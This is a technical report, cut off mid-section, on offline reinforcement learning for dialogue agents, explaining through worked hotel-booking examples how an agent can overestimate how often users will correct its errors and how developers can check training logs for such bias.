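# Offline reinforcement learning for dialogue agents, and the mistaken belief that users will correct the agent's errors

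## Learning to hold a conversation from recorded dialogues

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people to get something done, such as tracing a lost parcel or finding out what a patient needs. Developers can train one by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns from numerical rewards which actions lead to good results. The program usually learns by trying actions out, but in offline reinforcement learning it learns only from a fixed set of recorded interactions. For a dialogue agent, these are transcripts of past conversations, each with some indication of how it ended, and the agent doesn't talk with users until training is over.

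An agent trained offline learns how people react only from the transcripts. The people in them may seem more patient and attentive than the people the agent will later talk to, either because the transcripts are unrepresentative or because the training method uses them selectively. The agent may then take risks that succeed only if users catch its mistakes. This problem has no settled name. Researchers working on simulated driving and games use the terms "optimism bias" and "luck", and much of the theory comes from their work rather than from work on dialogue.

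### A conversation as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which describes repeated choices with uncertain outcomes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the probability of starting in each state, a reward function and a discount factor.

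Dialogue fits the scheme fairly naturally. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the whole conversation so far, including the user's latest message, and the action as the agent's next message. The next state is the conversation with that message and the user's reply added. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same model and explains that the transition probabilities describe how a human user, whom the agent cannot control, responds at each turn. These probabilities are the user dynamics, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent sends message a in state s.

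A policy, π, assigns a probability to each action in each state. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the agent's side of the recordings, whether a call-centre worker or an older program. Each step has a reward. In many commercial settings, the reward is zero until the conversation ends and then depends on the outcome. The return is the sum of the rewards in one conversation, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 favours quick success. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

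Most methods get there by way of two quantities. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The V-value, V(s), is the expected return from s before the agent has chosen, which makes it the average of the Q-values in that state, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

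The sum runs over every possible next state s′. Each reply the user might give has a total equal to the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the conversation it leads to, and the value of the message is the average of these totals, weighted by the probability of each reply. For the best possible policy, V(s′) is the largest Q-value available in s′.

A made-up case shows how the best action can depend on T. A customer of a delivery firm writes that a parcel has not come. The agent can ask for the order number or pass the case to a human colleague. Solving the case earns 1, anything else earns 0, and γ is 1. The colleague solves 80 per cent of such cases, so handing over is worth 0.8. With the order number, the agent traces 90 per cent of parcels, but some customers give up when asked for it. If 80 per cent supply the number, asking is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the agent does better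 to hand over. Changing only the assumption about customers, from 80 to 95 per cent, raises the value of asking to 0.855 and makes it the better choice, although the agent is no more competent.

In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay from soon after ChatGPT's release, Levine calls conversation a partially observed problem because much of the relevant state is hidden in the two speakers' minds. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues model it that way in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022), treating the text so far as an observation, not as the full state. A customer who reads every line and one who is half watching television can produce identical transcripts until the agent makes a mistake. Any T that a developer estimates from transcripts is therefore an average over the users who appear in them.

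### Tokens and whole replies

The action can be a whole message or a single token, since a language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The shortest useful exchange has three turns: the customer reports the missing parcel, the agent replies "What is your order number?", and the customer types a number. At the utterance level, the agent has acted once, and the customer's reply was a matter of chance. At the token level (counting words and the question mark as one token each), it has acted seven times, the seventh action being a special token that ends the turn. The first six steps are deterministic. If the text so far is "What is your" and the agent adds "order", the next state is "What is your order" with probability one. *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient* (2017) already describes generation as a series of deterministic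 steps. For those six steps, the sum in the Bellman equation has a single term. It can have more than one only when the agent ends its turn, because only then does somebody else write. A car-selling task in *LMRL Gym* (2023), a set of benchmarks, makes this division explicit by having the policy produce the seller's tokens and the environment produce the buyer's.

Token-level training has to carry a reward from the end of the conversation back through hundreds or thousands of steps. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) reports that one token-level method took more than ten days to converge on a task where simple imitation of the better conversations took less than one. Training on whole utterances involves far fewer steps, but there are too many possible utterances to search for the one with the highest Q-value. *CHAI* (Verma, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids that search by having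 a language model propose five candidate messages, which the Q-function then scores. *ArCHer* combines the two levels by using a value function over whole utterances to supply the reward for a policy that picks tokens. *ATPO* (2026), a method for medical dialogue, uses the same two-level model.

The choice between the utterance level and the token level affects how an agent comes to misjudge users less than it might seem. As Zhou and colleagues point out, only the utterance level requires contact with the outside world, while token-level training can do without it. So in either formulation, a wrong estimate of what users will do enters at the end of the agent's turn. In the token-level version, the Bellman equation then passes the error back to every word that led up to it, unchanged except for discounting.

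### Why developers train on transcripts

The most obvious reason to train a dialogue agent on recorded conversations is money. Reinforcement learning by trial and error needs many trials, and in dialogue each one takes up a person's time. Levine and colleagues judge that this could be prohibitively expensive at the scale an effective conversational agent needs. They add that wherever a firm wants to fully or partly replace human operators, the conversations are already taking place and only need to be recorded.

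Learning through live conversation also puts users at risk, because a half-trained agent tries out replies, including bad ones, to learn their effects. In a medical example, Levine and colleagues rule out letting a partially trained policy treat patients; an agent that advises patients by chat raises a milder version of the same worry. A developer could replace the person with a simulated user, but Jiang and colleagues note that such simulators are hard to build and validate, and that none exists for many specialised tasks.

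Transcripts can also be used for imitation, in which a model learns to produce whatever the recorded agent said next. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same data differently. Levine gives the example of a technical-support desk with one friendly expert and one technically strong one. Imitating the most successful conversations would copy each expert where that expert did best. A method that learns values can also learn from a failed conversation that the friendly expert's small talk put an angry customer in a better mood, and from a different conversation that customers in a good mood sit through long repairs. Combining these lessons gives it a way to handle angry customers with hard problems, which neither expert ever managed. The inference that improves on imitation also exposes the method to mistakes about users, because it assumes that cheerful customers stay patient, and nobody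 in the recordings tested this on the customers the new policy will serve.

The better-known use of reinforcement learning on language models is preference training, in which people compare candidate replies to the same prompt and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Each episode ends with the reply. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SeeUPO*, observe that at the level of whole replies such a task reduces to a contextual bandit, a problem with a single decision and no next state. The calculation then doesn't involve T, so there is no need to predict the user. But the resulting agent is short-sighted. Zhou and colleagues say it typically packs as much information as it can into one answer, whereas an agent trained over several turns could first find out what the person wants. Levine remarked that the first ChatGPT almost never asked clarifying questions, and Wei, Chen and colleagues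 (2025), in *Grounded in Reality*, still called the default behaviour of language models largely passive.

The benefit of looking ahead varies with the task. In six negotiation games, Jiang and colleagues compared a policy trained on turn-level Q-values with one trained to maximise the immediate reward of each reply. The Q-value policy earned a higher discounted return in five of them. The margin was 0.12 in a game about dividing a pool of items (0.70 against 0.58) but only 0.01 in one about haggling over a price. A language model played the other party throughout, so these results are weak evidence of how the policies would perform against human negotiators.

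### From the 1990s to present use

According to Verma and colleagues, researchers have treated task-oriented dialogue as a Markov decision process since the 1990s. Early systems reduced a conversation to a few abstract states, chose an abstract action and filled in a template. Some trained against a fixed model of the user that their designers had estimated from human conversations. Neural networks later let the policy write its own sentences. Verma and colleagues combined offline reinforcement learning with a pretrained language model to bargain over second-hand goods, and Snell and colleagues applied the method at the token level in the same year. Since then, the models have grown far larger, and developers have used the training in live services.

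In one medical example, Wei and colleagues at Alibaba used 1,600 real conversations between pharmacists and patients to train an agent to question patients, and deployed a model trained this way in a large online health service. They note that in the offline setting, the developer does not know how users would respond to the agent and cannot query those responses during training. They avoid estimating long-run values by rewarding questions that seek information the pharmacist went on to collect in the transcript.

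*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes the vendor's own sales agent, Javo, which learned from 4.6 million commercial conversations. After an imitation stage, it was trained on 190,000 pairs of sellers' messages from matched points in different conversations, to prefer the message followed by progress towards a purchase over the one followed by a stall or an exit. In a randomised trial with live customers on 100 websites between May and September 2026, the agent raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with having no agent. The training signal is weaker evidence about the effect of the seller's words, because almost any message looks persuasive when the buyer has already decided to buy, and matching on the transcript cannot fully remove this bias.

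Few firms train a dialogue agent only once. Jiang and colleagues call the common pattern "batch online": a firm deploys a policy, logs conversations for days or weeks, retrains on that fixed batch and deploys again. Each retraining is an offline problem. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a case from food delivery, where they note that experiments on real customers face constraints. Their customer-service model was first trained on transcripts from the system it was to replace, then learned from its own inspected failures over five rounds. The method is a form of self-distillation and estimates no returns, so it is related to offline reinforcement learning but is not an instance of it. Inspectors found failures in 6.42 per cent of the model's conversations when it had been trained only on the old transcripts, compared with 4.60 per cent for the old system. After the five rounds,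 the model's figure was 1.97 per cent. The team's explanation is that some failures appear only once a model meets situations its own behaviour creates.

### Two ways to overrate an action

A dialogue agent that looks good on its transcripts but disappoints in use may have made either of two errors. Researchers have studied one of them far more than the other.

A common error is to overrate actions that rarely appear in the transcripts. Suppose the parcel agent considers promising a courier within the hour, which no recorded agent ever did. The Q-function still assigns that message a value, but nothing in the data constrains it. Levine and colleagues trace the problem to the goal of offline learning, since a policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by departing from it, and then it relies on estimates learned from a different distribution of actions. Choosing the action with the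 highest estimate makes the overrating worse. If ten untried messages are each truly worth 0.5, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.65. The agent picks that message, and the Bellman equation carries the excess back to the estimates for earlier turns. Verma and colleagues expect the problem to be especially severe in dialogue, because a Q-function trained on recorded responses is unlikely to be accurate for arbitrary strings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of the same effect in learned models of the environment, where a policy that maximises return is liable to find and exploit situations the model predicts badly.

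The other error concerns actions that are common in the transcripts. Suppose that in thousands of conversations, the recorded agents assumed that the customer meant the latest order instead of asking for the order number. When the assumption is wrong, the outcome depends on the correction rate, which is the share of the agent's errors that the user notices and corrects. An agent that overestimates this rate will overrate the shortcut, however often the shortcut appears in the transcripts.

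*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which studies simulated driving, most clearly separates optimism about how the environment will respond from errors about actions outside the data. In its example, one action gives a reward of 10 or −10 with equal chance, for an average of 0, and the other gives 6 or 4, for an average of 5. The data come from a policy that chose between them at random, so neither action is rare. Yet a method that looks for the trajectory with the highest return, or asks a model what to do to get 10, chooses the first action, as though the environment were bound to cooperate. The paper adds that the usual remedy in offline reinforcement learning, conservatism about actions outside the data, addresses a different problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that such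 failures persist even with unlimited data. Its experiments used games, but it lists holding a conversation among the real tasks where chance plays such a part.

Ten thousand recorded replies to a given message should give a roughly accurate estimate of users' behaviour, with little room to overrate the message, if the recorded users resemble future ones, the training method gives unhappy replies their due weight, and a user's chance of objecting did not depend on something the transcript leaves out. Any of these conditions can fail despite the large number of examples. More transcripts from the same source will reduce the error from having too few examples, but not the error from these failures. Pessimism, the deliberate lowering of value estimates where data are scarce, has the same limitation because it does not penalise messages that are common in the logs.

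Over-optimism about users means acting as if users will respond more favourably than they do in actual use. This assumption may be explicit in a model of the user, or only implicit in a value estimate or a policy. The rest of this report is mainly about this second error, rather than the better-known problem with rare actions.

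## How a policy comes to count on users correcting it

Suppose a guest writes to a hotel's booking assistant on Wednesday 10 June and asks for a room "for Friday". The guest may mean 12 June or 19 June. The assistant can ask which date the guest wants (ASK), or book one of the two and confirm the booking (GUESS).

In this made-up example, ASK always ends in the right booking, with a return of 0.8. The missing 0.2 stands for the guest's time and patience. GUESS picks the right date half the time, for a return of 1. When it picks the wrong one, the guest notices and corrects it with probability c, the correction rate, and the return is 0.7. Otherwise the guest has a room on the wrong night, and the return is 0. On average:

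GUESS = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7c = 0.5 + 0.35c

GUESS is better than asking, which is worth 0.8, only if c is above 0.857, meaning that guests catch more than six in seven wrong dates. If the true c is 0.3, GUESS is worth 0.605 and the agent should ask. An agent that believes c is 0.9 values GUESS at 0.815, so it guesses. It expects to gain 0.015 per request compared with asking, but at the true c it loses 0.195 on average.

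A mistaken c does no harm until it crosses the break-even point of 0.857. An agent that puts c at 0.8 is badly wrong about guests, but it values GUESS at 0.78 and correctly asks. If it puts c at 0.9, it guesses instead and incurs the full loss. For this decision, a developer therefore only needs to know whether the correction rate is above or below 0.857.

### Where the belief can sit

An agent can act on the belief that c is 0.9 without having an explicit model of guests.

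The belief is easiest to see in a user simulator, a program that plays the guest during training. If the simulated guest objects to 90 per cent of wrong dates, GUESS earns 0.815 on average in training, and the policy learns to guess. The same can happen when an agent uses simulation only to decide whether to ask. *CLEAT* (2026), a method for learning when to ask for clarification, compares asking with proceeding by sampling several continuations of the same conversation. Its estimate of the value of proceeding can be no better than the environment that produces those continuations, including any replies from the user.

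A Q-value can reflect the belief that users will correct errors even when training uses no simulator. Suppose the hotel's transcripts contain 1,000 guesses, of which 500 were right, 450 were wrong and corrected by guests, and 50 were wrong and never corrected. If these outcomes return 1, 0.7 and 0, the average return is (500 + 450 × 0.7) / 1,000, or 0.815. The training program stores that number as the value of GUESS without estimating a correction rate. If the transcripts overstate how often guests correct errors, the stored value is too high.

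A bias in how a program calculates values can have the same effect as a false belief about the environment. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) proves this for a cautious method. At each step, the method draws several candidate models of the environment and calculates the value using one of the less favourable ones. This gives the same result as an ordinary calculation in a single environment whose transition probabilities are shifted towards bad outcomes. Using one of the more favourable models would shift them towards good outcomes.

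A policy trained by imitation can act as if users will correct it, even though it learns no value estimates. Suppose the hotel's telephone staff used to guess the date and read it back, and callers nearly always caught a wrong one, so guessing was sensible. A model trained to reproduce the staff's words in a chat window learns to guess too, but its users may not check the date as carefully as the callers did. Imitating only the successful conversations can make matters worse, because some of them succeeded by luck, as Paster and colleagues point out.

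A general-purpose language model may have such a habit before the hotel trains it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave several models ambiguous questions. In one version, the model's answer ended the conversation, and in the other, a simulated user could correct it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions in either version. When the user could correct it, it asked almost none under all but one of the methods the team used to steer it. The team suggests that the model's training may be the reason, but did not test this.

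Even if the belief has no fixed location, a developer can look for it in the agent's choices. The developer could replace ASK with an option that has a guaranteed return, and raise that return until the agent stops guessing. An agent that stops guessing at 0.815 behaves as if c were (0.815 − 0.5) / 0.35, or 0.9.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned a similar idea into a theorem. They offer an agent a series of either-or goals and use its choices to work out which goal it is more likely to achieve. If the agent can handle goals made of n successive steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, its choices reveal each transition probability P to within

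√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07. An agent trained without an explicit model can therefore still contain a model. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random, neither of which is true of most dialogue agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

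These theorems show that agents competent at a wide range of goals encode a roughly accurate picture of their environment. A booking assistant with one narrow task need not contain any coherent picture of its guests, accurate or not. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) deals directly with mistaken beliefs in people operating machines such as robots. It assumes that a person acts almost optimally given some internal model of how the machine responds, then searches for the model that best explains the person's actions.

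Applying that approach to the hotel agent would require care, because different beliefs can lead to the same choice. An agent that correctly put c at 0.3 would also guess if it believed its first choice of date was right 75 per cent of the time, because GUESS would then be worth about 0.80, just above ASK. That agent would be wrong about what guests mean by "Friday", and better data on corrections would not fix the mistake.

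### Conditioning on success

So far, the agent has made mistakes because its information about guests was wrong. It can also make mistakes when c is perfectly accurate, if the training method works backwards from success. Such methods are based on control as inference, which treats choosing an action as a probability problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) presents this theory for reinforcement learning in general and does not discuss dialogue.

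The method attaches a yes-or-no variable to each step, which records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" rises exponentially with the reward:

P(optimal) = exp(reward / α)

The temperature, α, sets how sharply success depends on reward. Rewards must be zero or negative so that the probability of success never exceeds 1. A developer can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward. The method then uses Bayes' rule to infer which action the agent probably took, assuming every step was optimal, instead of searching for the action with the best average return.

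In the hotel example, the only reward comes at the end. Subtract 1 from each return and set α to 0.1. A conversation with a return of 1 then counts as a success with probability exp(0), which is 1. For a return of 0.8 the probability is exp(−2), or 0.135; for 0.7 it is exp(−3), or 0.050; and for 0 it is exp(−10), or about 0.00005. Asking therefore succeeds with probability 0.135. With the true c of 0.3, guessing succeeds with probability

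0.5 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.050 + 0.35 × 0.00005 = 0.507

Success is about 3.75 times as likely after GUESS as after ASK. If the two actions start out equally likely, GUESS accounts for 79 per cent of the successes, so the inferred policy guesses 79 per cent of the time. It guesses this often even though guessing has the lower average return and the calculation used the correct c.

Taking logarithms turns these probabilities into values. Levine derives the resulting rule, or backup, for calculating a Q-value from the values of the states that may follow. With the temperature written in, as Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, has it, the rule is:

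Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + α log Σ T(s′ | s, a) exp( V(s′) / α )

The ordinary Bellman equation takes the average of V over the user's possible replies. This one takes the exponential of each value first, averages the results and then takes the logarithm, so a single very good reply can dominate the sum. On the original scale of returns, it gives:

GUESS = 0.1 × log( 0.5e¹⁰ + 0.15e⁷ + 0.35e⁰ ) = 0.932

ASK stays at 0.8, because its outcome is certain. The figure of 0.932 is higher than any correction rate could justify, since GUESS would be worth only 0.85 if guests caught every error. The extra comes from a second kind of optimism, about what the guest meant, as the inferred probabilities show:

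| Outcome of GUESS | Return | True probability, c = 0.3 | Probability given success, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | 0.50 | 0.985 |
| Wrong date, guest corrects it | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Wrong date, nobody notices | 0 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |

Conditioning on success has changed the transition probabilities as well as the choice of action. Most of the change is in the chance of picking the right date, which has risen from 0.5 to 0.985. But the share of wrong guesses that guests correct has also risen, from 0.3 to 0.998.

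Levine explains that the calculation in effect gives the agent some control over its environment, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. The penalty is α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the probabilities in the last column, GUESS would return 0.996 on average. Subtracting the penalty of 0.063 for assuming that guests behave this way leaves about 0.932.

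At a high temperature α, pretending carries a large penalty, so the value of GUESS approaches its true average of 0.605. At a low temperature, it approaches 1, the value of the best possible outcome. GUESS has a higher value than ASK when α is below about 0.385.

*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) proves that the policy obtained by conditioning on success is a limiting case of risk-seeking control, in which an agent prefers variable outcomes to steady ones with the same average. The backup adds a bonus approximately proportional to the variance of the outcomes. GUESS gets a large bonus because its returns range from 0 to 1, while ASK gets none.

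With deterministic transitions, the bonus disappears, so in a token-level agent, this optimism too arises only at the end of the agent's turn.

### Holding the user's behaviour fixed

Levine's remedy is to let the inference change only the policy. The inferred transition probabilities must equal the true ones, which means that the agent may choose its words but not the guest's reply. Working through the same derivation under that restriction gives:

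Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

The exponentials now apply only in the second sum, which runs over the agent's own actions. This makes sense because the agent can pick the best of its actions. The rule goes back to a plain average over the user's replies, so GUESS is worth 0.605 again. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy now guesses 12 per cent of the time instead of 79.

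The remaining 12 per cent comes from the randomness that a positive temperature adds to the policy. Rawat notes that such policies give some probability even to catastrophic actions. Lowering the temperature removes the remaining guesses if the transitions are fixed. If they are not fixed, lowering it eventually makes the agent guess every time.

In variational inference, which approximates a complicated distribution by the closest member of a simpler family, the remedy is to allow only distributions with the true dynamics. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) adopts this restriction from Levine and notes that without it, under one common simplification, the inferred dynamics are skewed towards high-value states. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) makes a similar distinction between what an agent controls and what it does not, for methods that condition a policy on future outcomes.

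Holding the dynamics fixed removes the optimism that the calculation added, but it does not correct errors in the estimated dynamics, including any optimism that came from the data. If the hotel has estimated T from transcripts in which guests corrected 90 per cent of wrong dates, the repaired calculation gives GUESS a value of 0.815. At a temperature of 0.1, the policy then guesses 54 per cent of the time, and this share rises towards 100 per cent as the temperature falls.

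### When relying on correction is right

An agent that never relied on users to correct it would ask too many questions. Suppose a guess is right with probability p, a corrected error returns v, and asking returns A. Guessing is then the better choice when

c > (A − p) / ((1 − p)v)

With the hotel's figures, the right-hand side is 0.857. If correcting the date took one tap, so that v rose from 0.7 to 0.95, the threshold would fall to 0.63. If the guess were also right 70 per cent of the time, it would fall to 0.35. But if v were 0.6 or lower, as it might be for a non-refundable booking, and the guess were still right only half the time, guessing could not beat asking even if guests caught every error.

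Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an assistant, REVOIR, that compares answering immediately with asking a question before each reply. It values an immediate answer by simulating the user's possible corrections, estimating how much better its second answer would be, and subtracting a penalty for the correction. It values a question in the same way, by simulating the user's answers to it.

The team ran REVOIR on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, with the highest limits on how many words it could use without penalty. The model asked 5.57 questions per conversation when its answer was final. When the user could correct it, it asked 2.58 questions and received 1.27 corrections. Its answers scored about the same in both cases, 0.55 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Relying on corrections saved effort in this test because the simulated user supplied them.

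Real people may be less reliable than the simulated user at catching errors. The team had nine people read logged conversations in the role of the user, knowing what the user had meant, and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user had rejected 18 of the answers compared, and people agreed with only 8 of those rejections. In six of the other ten, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user had meant. The sample is small, and the simulated user also accepted seven answers that people rejected. Still, a user is most likely to miss an error when the answer looks good.

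The team also tried an inattentive simulated user who, when asked to clarify, replied vaguely a fifth of the time, for example by telling the assistant to use its best guess. REVOIR scored higher than the best other method or within 0.004 of it. Vague replies at least warn the agent that the user is not helping, a warning it doesn't get when a guest accepts the wrong Friday without noticing.

Correction works well when the user can see the error and fix it in a few words. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which ChatGPT gave the mean of some scores as 11. The student asked whether it should be 12.167, ChatGPT agreed, and the student went on to the next question. The student evidently already had the right figure. A student without it might have accepted 11, and the transcript would contain no sign of an error.

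Users may not correct an agent's error even when it shows them its interpretation. In *Who's That Player?* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 16 people watched football in a headset and asked spoken questions about the match. The system displayed its interpretation of each question, for example by marking the player it had identified. In some trials, the researchers deliberately made it choose a plausible but wrong interpretation, and viewers corrected only 38 per cent of these. They were least likely to do so when a correction needed precise wording, and the researchers conclude that the effort of correcting limited corrections more than how clearly the system showed its interpretation. At that rate, the hotel's GUESS would have a value of 0.633, well below that of ASK. Hotel guests have more at stake than people watching a match, so they may correct errors more often, but they would have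 to do so more than twice as often for GUESS to be the better choice.

A result that looks finished, such as a booking confirmation, may also discourage users from checking it. Anthropic's *AI fluency index*, published in February 2026, compared conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document or code, with those in which it did not. Users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context when there was an artifact, and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. People may use artifacts for different kinds of task, so the comparison does not show that the finished look caused the difference.

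The agent's wording can affect the correction rate. A guest who meant the 19th can't see the mistake in "You're booked for Friday" but can see it in "You're booked for Friday 12 June." Lee and colleagues' evidence suggests that the hotel should also make the date easy to change, for instance with a button for the 19th beside the confirmation.

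## Checking the logs for misleading evidence about users

An agent that learns from a hotel's transcripts can come to expect guests to correct 90 per cent of wrong dates, even though they have corrected only 30 per cent. This false belief comes from how people selected, staged or recorded the conversations, or from how the training program pairs the agent's messages with the guests' replies. A developer can check for six such problems before training. The check for missing conversations should come first, because they distort the counts that the other checks rely on.

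### Failures missing from the export

Suppose the hotel's old assistant guessed the date 2,000 times and was wrong 1,000 times. Guests corrected 300 of the wrong dates in the chat and missed the other 700. Most of those 700 guests discovered the mistake later and cancelled. An analyst then prepares the training data by exporting mainly the conversations that led to a completed stay:

| Outcome of GUESS | Return | Full log | Export |
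|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong date, guest corrects it | 0.7 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong date, nobody notices | 0 | 700 | 33 |
| **Apparent correction rate** | | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| **Average return** | | 0.605 | 0.908 |

In the export, the correction rate is 300/333, or 0.90, and GUESS seems to be worth 1,210/1,333, or 0.908. If guests really corrected 90 per cent of wrong dates, GUESS would be worth only 0.815. The export's figure is higher because dropping the failures also raises the share of right guesses from 50 to 75 per cent.

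To find the problem, the developer has to use the raw database, count every conversation from its first message, and match each one with later cancellations and complaints. Reading the exported transcripts won't reveal it, since each transcript is accurate. Here the export kept every conversation that ended well but fewer than 5 per cent of those with an unnoticed error. Exporting a random sample of all conversations avoids this bias. If the developer only has the filtered export but knows what the filter removed, counting each of the 33 failures about 21 times brings the average return back to 0.605. That estimate is fragile because 33 conversations represent 700, and weighting can't help if the filter removed every failure.

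Even a complete log can mislead a developer who finds errors by looking for complaints. The developer counts the 700 unnoticed errors as successes and finds only the 300 that users corrected. The correction rate then appears to be 300/300, or 1, and the value of GUESS appears to be 0.955.

Complaints appear to be a poor guide to failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection, dating from 2023 and 2024. Claude marked 62,557 of them as failures. Users gave a clear sign of the problem in 12 per cent of the failures and no overt sign in 79 per cent; the other 9 per cent were mixed. In the most common pattern, the user left. The 79 per cent partly reflects how short the conversations were, since 63 per cent of the whole sample had a single user message, which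 left no later message in which to object. Among failures in longer conversations, 50 per cent had no overt sign.

Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. Silent assumptions, the hotel assistant's kind of error, fell less steeply, from 15.8 per cent of the original answers to 10 per cent of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the hotel, the best safeguard is to check a random sample of guesses against something outside the chat, such as the date the guest finally stayed.

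### People paid to finish the task

A developer who has no customer conversations may hire people to play customers. Each role-player gets a card with a task, such as booking a room for Friday 19 June, and is paid for completing it. The role-player knows which date is right, can compare the confirmation with the card, and has no reason to try another hotel. A real guest may be less sure of the date and less patient.

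Older research on telephone systems shows how much the task affects what people correct. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, studied participants working through set scenarios with RoomLine, which reserved conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. On 118 occasions, RoomLine misheard a detail and mentioned the wrong value in passing, and the participant did not correct it at first. From the counts Bohus gives, participants later returned to 47 of the 61 errors that interfered with the task, but to only 2 of the 57 that did not, such as an unwanted request for a whiteboard.

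In a role-play, whoever writes the cards decides which errors matter. If every card specifies a date, nearly every role-player will correct an agent that gets the date wrong. The same people may ignore a wrong bed type that would annoy a real guest.

Role-players may also be unusually persistent. *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, by Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006), analysed 152 calls in which 39 students used a train-information system to complete set tasks. Of 311 first attempts to correct an error, 143 led to a second attempt, 49 to a fourth and 4 to an eighth. Customers who could hang up and look at a timetable might have given up sooner.

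A developer who suspects this problem can check whether almost no conversations were abandoned and whether corrections cluster on the details printed on the cards. Role-played conversations are still useful for learning how people phrase a correction, but the correction rate should come from real users. A sample of 50 wrong guesses is enough to distinguish a rate of 0.3 from the break-even rate of 0.857, since sampling error would rarely exceed 13 percentage points. If only role-players are available, the developer can at least pay them regardless of the result and allow them to give up.

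### An earlier agent that made its errors easy to see

Suppose the old assistant wrote "I've assumed you mean Friday 12 June. Is that right?" and the new one writes only "You're booked for Friday." If the training program labels both messages GUESS, it will estimate how often guests correct the new message using only their replies to the old one.

RoomLine used two wordings that differed in much this way. Sometimes it asked outright whether it had heard correctly, as in "Did you say 10 a.m.?", and sometimes it mentioned the value while moving on, as in "starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" When RoomLine asked outright about a wrong value, participants failed to correct it in 29 of 279 cases (10 per cent). When it mentioned a wrong value in passing, they failed to correct it straight away in 118 of 229 cases (51.5 per cent). They corrected 49 of those 118 later, so they eventually corrected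 70 per cent of the wrong values mentioned in passing.

With the hotel's figures, GUESS would be worth about 0.81, slightly more than ASK, if users corrected errors as often as they did after outright questions. At the immediate correction rate for passing mentions it would be worth 0.67, and even at the eventual rate only 0.745. However, the difference between these rates may not be due to wording alone. RoomLine tended to ask outright when it had little confidence in what it had heard, and chose its action at random only a fifth of the time, so the two wordings followed different kinds of error. An outright question also takes up a user turn, as ASK does, so an old assistant that always asked for confirmation used extra turns to get its high correction rate.

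RoomLine's own rules relied on users to object. If the program mentioned a value in passing and the caller neither objected nor gave a new one, it usually raised its confidence in the old value to 0.95. By Bohus's counts, participants did not challenge 118 wrong values and at most 554 right ones, so at most 82 per cent of the unchallenged values were right.

The developer can check the log by sorting the guesses by wording and calculating the correction rate for each wording. If the rates differ widely, the training program should treat the wordings as separate actions. If the old assistant always stated the date, the log contains no evidence about how guests react when an assistant leaves it out. In that case, the developer can make the new agent state the date too, or first try the shorter message on a small number of guests.

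### Replies addressed to a different agent

Many training programs step through a recorded conversation one turn at a time. At each turn, the learner proposes a message and the program scores it. The program then moves to the next turn of the recording, which contains the old agent's message and the user's reply to it, but not the learner's message.

Suppose the old assistant asked "The 12th or the 19th?" and the guest replied "The 19th." At the same point, the learner proposes booking the 12th. At the next turn, the conversation contains the old assistant's question and the guest's answer, so the learner books the 19th and its mistake has no consequences.

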